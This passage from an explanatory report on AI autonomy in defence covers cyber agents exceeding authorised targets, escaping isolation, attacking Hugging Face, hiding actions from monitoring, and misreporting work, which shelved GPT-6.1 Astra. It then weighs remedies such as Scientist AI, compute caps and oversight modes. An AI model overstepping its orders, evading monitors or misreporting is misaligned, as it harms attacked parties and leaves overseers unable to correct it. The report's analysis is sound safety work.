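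In its own tests, by contrast, OpenAI found that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0% of the time, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. OpenAI also reported in Astra's system card, which describes the model's risks and test results, that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of 54,000 internal coding tasks.

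Part of the explanation may be that AISI counted completed attacks, which require skill as well as a tendency to exceed the task. For example, if both models attempted such an attack in 40% of runs, and Astra succeeded in 73% of its attempts and Sol in 16%, they would complete attacks in about 29% and 6% of runs. Astra might then be no more inclined than Sol to exceed its authority, but more skilled at carrying out attacks. The tests also covered different situations, and OpenAI acknowledges that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. A commander could not safely conclude from the 0% figure that Astra would stay within its orders on an unfamiliar task.

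### Were these only misconfigured tests?

Developers reasonably object to the more alarming accounts of these incidents because testers in both the OpenAI and AISI cases had switched off safeguards that protect ordinary users, and some tasks were impossible or appeared to be. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. In a separate account of the AISI tests, OpenAI pointed out that the instructions named the networks the agents could attack but did not explain how they could use the internet. AISI stresses that no agent broke out of its virtual machine.

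OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face attack to a rare combination of impossible tasks, a very persistent model and agents that influenced one another. It also reports that the monitoring on its commercial products would have identified the activity as unsafe. If so, the incident is poor evidence of how often an ordinary customer's agent will attack someone.

Misconfiguration does not explain all of these incidents. OpenAI intended its agents to be isolated, but they got out by finding flaws its engineers did not know about. The first attempt in May came from an agent that had been asked to fill in a spreadsheet, not to carry out a cyberattack. In the AISI tests, some agents went beyond the task even when they had everything they needed to solve it properly. Clearer instructions might have helped there, but many of the Hugging Face agents had already recognised that they were out of bounds.

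The reply is weakest for military use, because armed forces would deliberately recreate many of these conditions. A cyber agent that refuses to attack is useless in an offensive operation, so its operators would want the filters off. They would also want it to persist when a method fails and to share discoveries with other agents. Its task may be impossible, like some of those in ExploitGym, because the enemy network may have no weakness of the kind it has orders to use. An agent that can break into hostile systems can usually break into similar friendly ones, so its operators would have to rely on isolation and monitoring, which failed at OpenAI.

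Configuration errors are also normal in complicated systems. The Patriot battery that shot down a British jet in 2003 had no codes loaded for one of its identification modes. A safeguard that works only when every setting is right gives little protection in a war, when people change settings quickly and under pressure.

### OpenAI's Critical level and the restricted release of Astra

AI companies try to anticipate such dangers with capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they promise to add safeguards. OpenAI sets its thresholds in a document called the Preparedness Framework. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches the High level for cybersecurity if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches the Critical level if it can do either of the following:

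- find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them, without human intervention
- devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal

Both criteria require autonomy, meaning the model has to do the work without a person guiding it. A High model must have adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model must also have them during development. The development requirement matters because the main model in the Hugging Face attack was internal, so a rule that applied only to released products would not have covered it.

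On 1 September 2026, OpenAI classified Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. *Path to Astra* reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI also tested it on 20 newer ones in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better than Sol and also found and used two previously unreported flaws.

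Irregular, an outside security company, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model was a sharp improvement over Sol, including in attacks on previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mobile systems. But Astra failed most of the medium and hard challenges and all the top-category ones. It is a matter of judgement whether this amounts to "many" well-protected critical systems, and OpenAI decided it was safer to apply the stricter level.

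OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later. It gave the full cyber functions only to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), while the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. The company also announced a programme to admit more users and loosen their restrictions.

This arrangement limits who can use Astra's cyber functions and what Astra may do for everyone else. In the terms used for defence systems, OpenAI restricted access and authority but left the capability to attack in place. That is why AISI could still observe this capability with the filters off, and why OpenAI can offer it to approved users.

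That is a sensible choice for a company that also wants the model to help defenders find flaws in their own systems. But it makes safety depend on the filters, the people who choose the approved users, and the security of the model itself. If a spy stole a copy, the filters would not necessarily come with it. The restrictions also do little to stop an approved user's agent from exceeding its task, because the user is allowed to turn on the dangerous functions. For that, OpenAI relies on monitoring and on training the model to stay within its scope. In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI reported that the model was significantly less likely than Sol to bypass controls or take excessive access in simulated office work. But it also reported that auditors need methods beyond reading a model's written reasoning.

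### Pauses in training and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI also paused training of its most advanced models twice. In August it announced that it had stopped for two weeks after identifying security risks in Astra (Miranda, 2026, *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados*). In September it paused again after an internal research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates this incident to 2 September, but earlier reports gave 20 September, which fits better with a pause that OpenAI announced around the 25th.

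At the end of the month, OpenAI called off the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty. OpenAI said the model fell short at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what kind of work it had done, as quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). These faults are worse together because a supervisor who gets a misleading account of an agent's work may not correct it when it exceeds its orders.

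OpenAI had a commercial reason to release the model, so its decision is fairly good evidence that the problem was real. It also shows that a company can detect at least some of these faults before release. However, OpenAI ran the tests and decided what counted as a pass, and no outside body could have required it to stop.

Training resumed on 1 October without internet access. To check its defences, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they found more previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported more weaknesses from a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed all the flaws that affected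 its product safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. The company claimed that the new model was more efficient, followed users' directions more closely when producing documents, and beat Anthropic's strongest Fable model on a test of professional work. Bloomberg's account of the launch gives no figure for how often the model stays within its authorised scope, the issue that had led OpenAI to hold back its predecessor.

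## Proposals to separate capability from autonomy

OpenAI restricted Astra with filters and monitoring but left it a capable agent. Some researchers would rather build a capable system that does not act at all. Others want governments to limit AI capabilities, or want people to decide for each task how much a machine may do alone.

### Scientist AI

The most detailed plan for a capable system that doesn't act comes from Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a pioneer of modern AI. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and ways to affect the world. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would have plenty of intelligence, no goals and very few ways to affect anything. It has two parts:

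- A world model produces theories that could explain the observations, and weighs them by how probable they are.
- An inference machine uses all the theories together to give the probability of an answer to a question.

For example, an officer might ask whether an aircraft on the radar will turn towards the coast. The world model gives a probability of 0.8 to the theory that it is an airliner and 0.2 to the theory that it is a bomber. An airliner would turn 5% of the time and a bomber 90% of the time, so the probability of a turn is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 22%. A system that relied only on the most likely theory would report 5% and make the officer overconfident.

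Scientist AI's training data also separates facts from claims. Ordinary language models learn to imitate what people write, including lies and selfish plans. If an enemy ministry announces that it has destroyed a bridge, Scientist AI would record the announcement as a claim and separately estimate whether the bridge is still standing.

Bengio and his co-authors also want to use Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents. An agent would propose an action, Scientist AI would estimate the chance of harm, and ordinary code would block the action if the chance was too high. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) compares that chance with the chance of harm if the agent does nothing. This matters in defence, where waiting can be dangerous. If cutting off part of a network under attack has a 20% chance of causing harm and leaving it connected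 has a 50% chance, a guardrail with a flat limit of 5% would block the safer choice.

Their 2026 paper tries to prove that such a predictor is unlikely to develop hidden goals. Training would reward it for explaining a fixed set of data, and never for what happens after people read its answers. The main result is a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

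R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those that fit the training objective equally well, before training favours any of them. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If, for illustration, R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a predictor would have to give many mutually consistent false reassurances to cause serious harm. They expect C to be small because nothing in training should favour such a pattern.

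The argument leaves out some of the main military dangers. It concerns harms that a single wrong answer is unlikely to cause, but one wrong answer about a missile warning could start a war. It also assumes that nobody has chosen the data to mislead the system, as an enemy would try to do. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the argument does not by itself cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or agents that people build on top of the predictor.

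Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. In January 2026 he told Fortune he was "very confident" that AI without hidden goals was possible. The Canadian and German governments have since backed LawZero with C$300 million, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. But the research that LawZero lists includes no test of a working Scientist AI. The listed experiment tests whether existing language models can detect disturbances to their own internal activity. The step that would sort ordinary text into facts and claims has a set of requirements but no finished algorithm.

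LawZero's more modest immediate aim is a guardrail that companies can attach to existing models, according to The Logic. Even this may be expensive. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* quotes Bengio as saying that the guardrail must be "at least as smart as the AI agent" it monitors. A military guardrail would then need about as much capability as the cyber agent it checked, which would make it worth stealing too.

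*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that a guardrail can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if an algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the rule. A rule such as "send no command to an address outside this list" is easy to check, but "send no program that will ever disable a friendly radar" can't be checked in every case, because no algorithm can work out what every possible program will eventually do. A guardrail that blocked every violation of the second rule would also have to block infinitely many harmless programs. The proof doesn't give an error rate, so a guardrail could still work very well in practice, but it is a reason to prefer simple rules about addresses and commands to rules about distant consequences.

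### Bounded services and limits on agents

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, the engineer Eric Drexler argued that many separate AI services could provide very broad capability without a single agent that has broad goals. Each service would do a bounded task with limited time and resources. In a military headquarters, one service might find vehicles in satellite images, another might plan supply routes, and a third might check the plans for errors, but none would have the goal of winning the war.

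Unlike Scientist AI, this model allows some services to act, as long as their tasks stay bounded. Much military software already fits it. Its weak point is how the services are coordinated. Officers keep control of the overall plan if they choose which service to use next. But if they give that job to a language model with access to all the services, they have built the kind of agent Davidovic worries about, even though each service is narrow.

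Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, draw a line between agents instead. They worked at Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents attacked the following year. Their scale has five levels, which depend on how much of a program the AI model controls:

1. The model produces text, and the text has no effect on what the program does next.
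2. The model chooses between paths that the developers wrote.
3. The model chooses which tool to run, and with what inputs.
4. The model decides which steps to take and when to stop.
5. The model writes new code and runs it.

Mitchell and colleagues would stop before the fifth level of autonomy, at which an agent writes its own code and can create security holes that nobody foresaw. At the first four levels, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can, for example, block communication with outsiders. Mitchell and colleagues compared the benefits and risks that product descriptions and earlier research attribute to agents, and found no clear benefit from full autonomy. They did not measure how often agents at each level cause harm, so their conclusion is a reasoned judgement about risk.

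"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" defines full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints". The attack on Hugging Face supports the paper's concern about code, but it also makes the line between semi-autonomous and fully autonomous agents harder to draw. OpenAI had set constraints, and its agents got past them by finding flaws in the software. A developer may therefore believe it is running a semi-autonomous agent until the constraints fail.

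The scale is also poorly suited to weapons, because it measures control over software. The danger of a weapon depends more on what it can hit and whether people can call it back. The drone that hit Zaporizhzhia probably wrote no code, so it would rank well below a coding assistant, yet nobody could stop it after launch.

### Will people turn tools into agents?

The best-known objection to AI that only answers questions comes from the writer Gwern Branwen's 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He argued that agents will outperform such tools because people have to read a tool's advice and carry it out, which slows it down. Agents can also learn better, because they can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how to use their computing time. Companies and armies that want the best results will therefore build agents or turn their existing tools into agents.

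The delay can be very large in cyber defence. One of the British institute's simulated attacks has 32 steps. A machine that needs one second per step would finish a task of that length in about half a minute. If an officer also spent three minutes approving each step, the task would take 97 minutes. At that pace, a tool that advises an officer would lose badly to an attacking agent. The argument is much weaker for a decision with one slow step, such as judging whether a missile warning is real, because the delay gives the officer time to check.

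Turning a tool into an agent takes little effort. A user asks the tool what to do next to reach a goal, does it, reports the result and asks again. A short program can run this loop without a person. Bengio and colleagues describe this method themselves and mention that somebody might use it "for military or economic purposes".

They reply that preventing it requires guardrails, security around the system, and law, as well as good design. They also dispute part of Gwern's argument about learning. They argue that scientific discovery does not need an agent with goals, because a system that estimates probabilities can work out which experiment would reduce its uncertainty most, and people can then run it. On competition, they accept that only global coordination can solve the problem, but hope coordination will be easier if countries can get most of the benefits of AI from safer systems.

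This addresses the worry about science better than the worry about armies. A defence ministry that owns a copy of the system also controls the security around it, and could remove the guardrail. If Scientist AI worked, however, it would still change the risk, because somebody would have to write a program that turns its answers into actions and connect that program to a network. Inspectors could look for both the program and the connection. A system with hidden goals may act on them without anyone making a decision that inspectors could detect.

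### Limits on capability itself

The opposite approach is to stop AI systems from becoming capable enough to be dangerous, whether or not they act alone. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, were among the signatories.

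In September 2026, Alex Sobel introduced a bill in the British Parliament to ban superintelligence, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced one in the US Congress. No government has enacted such a ban. In the same month, Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for slower progress, outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between the companies on the pace of development, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Such evaluators can report a danger sooner, but they do not limit how capable the next model will be.

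Treaty drafts do set such a limit. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. MIRI, the institute where Soares worked on corrigibility, later produced a more detailed plan. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the number of calculations used to train a model.

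The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on numbers with decimal places. The table shows the proposed rules and how long such training would take on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, the largest group the plan allows outside monitored facilities. The times assume each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second.

| Size of training run | Rule | Time on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | Up to a week |
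| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring | A week to two years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited | More than two years |

To check compliance, the coalition would find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence and inspections, and track new ones from the factory. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to large installations until engineers could build reliable monitors into the chips. Compliance is easier to verify here than with a promise to keep people in charge of strikes, because chips are physical objects that few factories can make.

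Verification would still be difficult. At the same speed, about 130 chips could reach the prohibited level in 90 days. They would cost roughly $4 million at the price Scher and colleagues give, and a military base could easily hide them. Inspectors would also want access to the military sites that governments are least willing to open. Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak sensitive information, and their proposal relies partly on each country's own intelligence services to detect cheating.

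Better algorithms would make it easier to hide AI training. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the training needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years, a model that once took 130 chips would take about 15, which is below the limit for unmonitored groups. They therefore also want to restrict research into better algorithms, and to check compliance through interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers. They believe only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But an idea in someone's notes is much harder to find than a hall full of chips, and many scientists would object to the restrictions.

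### Why no threshold marks the danger point

A serious objection to these limits is that no particular amount of computing marks the point at which a system could take over a defence network. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce especially dangerous capabilities. Limits on training also don't account for what users add afterwards, such as tools, more time to work or thousands of copies for a model to cooperate with. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face shared their discoveries without needing more training.

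Test scores measure capability more directly, and AI companies already use them to decide when to add safeguards. But a score only describes how a model performs against the targets in the test. Suppose a model can break into one in every 1,000 well-protected computers. If a command network has 10 computers exposed to the internet, the model has a 1% chance of getting into at least one. If the network has 5,000, the chance is over 99%. The model's score is the same in both cases, so the score at which a model becomes dangerous also depends on the network. The model would also have to do much more than break into one computer to take over, and how much more depends on what that computer controls and how quickly the defenders respond.

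Like a speed limit, a limit on training can be useful without marking the exact point where danger begins. It has to be low enough to leave a margin of safety, so Scher and colleagues chose a low one. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about four times as much training as they would allow for a new model. The drawback of a low limit is that people lose the benefits of every safe system above it.

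Delay is a bigger problem for Scher and colleagues' plan, because the coalition has to act before anyone trains a dangerous system. They thought the plan would be sufficient if governments adopted it in late 2025. Since then, OpenAI has placed Astra at its Critical level for cyberattacks. A cap on new training would not remove Astra or stop people from running it. Governments that considered Astra too dangerous would also need to control the use of existing models, which Scher and colleagues say would require more invasive measures.

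A training limit would also do little about existing autonomous weapons. The guidance modules on Ukrainian drones run narrow software, and Patriot's automatic mode long predates large AI models. The plan targets general systems and explicitly permits safe AI for particular applications. It might prevent a future agent from running an entire war, but people would still need separate rules for drones that hit the wrong building. The argument from competition also applies, since any country that stayed out could gain an advantage over those that joined.

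### Autonomy by task and consequence

A less drastic option is to allow capable systems but vary their autonomy with the task. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) propose this for critical infrastructure such as power, water and transport. They reject both full automation and reliance on a single human override. They argue that AI copes well with normal variation but poorly with crises unlike any in its training data. People are better at interpreting unfamiliar situations, although stress and too much information damage their judgement.

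They describe four modes of oversight:

| Mode | What people do | Suitable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated (human out of the loop) | Nothing in routine operation, but designers build in limits and fallbacks | Balancing electrical loads in milliseconds |
| Human on the loop | Watch, interrupt or take over | Predictive maintenance and steady operation |
| Human in the loop | Approve each important action beforehand | Restoring service and reconfiguring a network |
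| Human in command | Set goals, safety limits and rules for escalation | Large failures, disasters and cyber warfare |

The last mode concerns the rules within which a machine works, so it can apply alongside any of the others. Sharma and Pursiainen expect operators to combine the modes and switch between them. Their proposal draws on the European Union's AI Act, which allows full automation of critical infrastructure but requires effective human oversight, including, where relevant, built-in limits that the system cannot override. The Act does not apply to AI used only for military purposes, so an armed force would have to adopt such a requirement itself.

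Predictive maintenance at a military base is a fairly easy case because an unnecessary inspection takes only an afternoon. Software reads the temperature and vibration of the backup generators and predicts which one will fail. It can order an inspection without waiting for approval, while an engineer watches and can cancel the order.

Switching off a generator for repair is a more serious decision. Suppose the base has three generators and needs two during a power cut, and each has a 5% chance of failing that day. With all three available, the chance of having too little power is about 0.7%. With one under repair, it is almost 10%. Although this is still maintenance, the software should therefore need approval to take a generator out of service, especially if an attack is likely.

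Isolating part of the base's power grid during an attack involves more than one mode of control. If a damaged cable causes a dangerous surge, automatic switches have to disconnect it within milliseconds to stop the fault from spreading, which is too fast for an officer to approve. Deciding which buildings should get the remaining power is slower and has larger consequences, so an officer should approve the software's plan. The base commander should decide beforehand which services come first, for example by putting the air-defence radar and the clinic ahead of the workshops.

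An attacker could exploit the automatic part by sending false fault signals that make the base cut off its own radar. The commander can limit the damage in advance. If five cables supply different areas, the commander might let the software disconnect one by itself but require approval for a second. A successful deception would then cut power to one area instead of all five. The radar should also have its own generator, because it might be in the area that loses power.

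This limit could also allow a real fault to spread while the software waits for approval to disconnect a second cable. Physical protection switches on each cable could prevent that. They would respond to the current in the cable, not to commands from the AI system, so a false message could not trigger them. The one-cable limit would apply only to decisions the software makes from reports and predictions.

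Communications may also fail during the attack. As with the robot ambulance whose radio failed, the commander has to decide beforehand what the software may do if nobody answers. The commander might let it disconnect the workshops but never the command post.

Sharma and Pursiainen present a framework but report no trial of it, so it is unclear how well operators would manage switching modes. Who makes the switch is especially important, because if the AI system decides whether an event is a routine fault or an attack, it also decides how closely people supervise it. A person or a simple measurement, such as the number of cables already disconnected, should therefore trigger the stricter mode.

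Each mode also needs matching limits on access. The maintenance software needs readings from the generators but not control of the switches. If engineers give it a one-way connection that carries readings out but no commands in, it cannot shut down the grid. The software that isolates cables has to control some switches, so it needs the closest monitoring and the most thorough testing.
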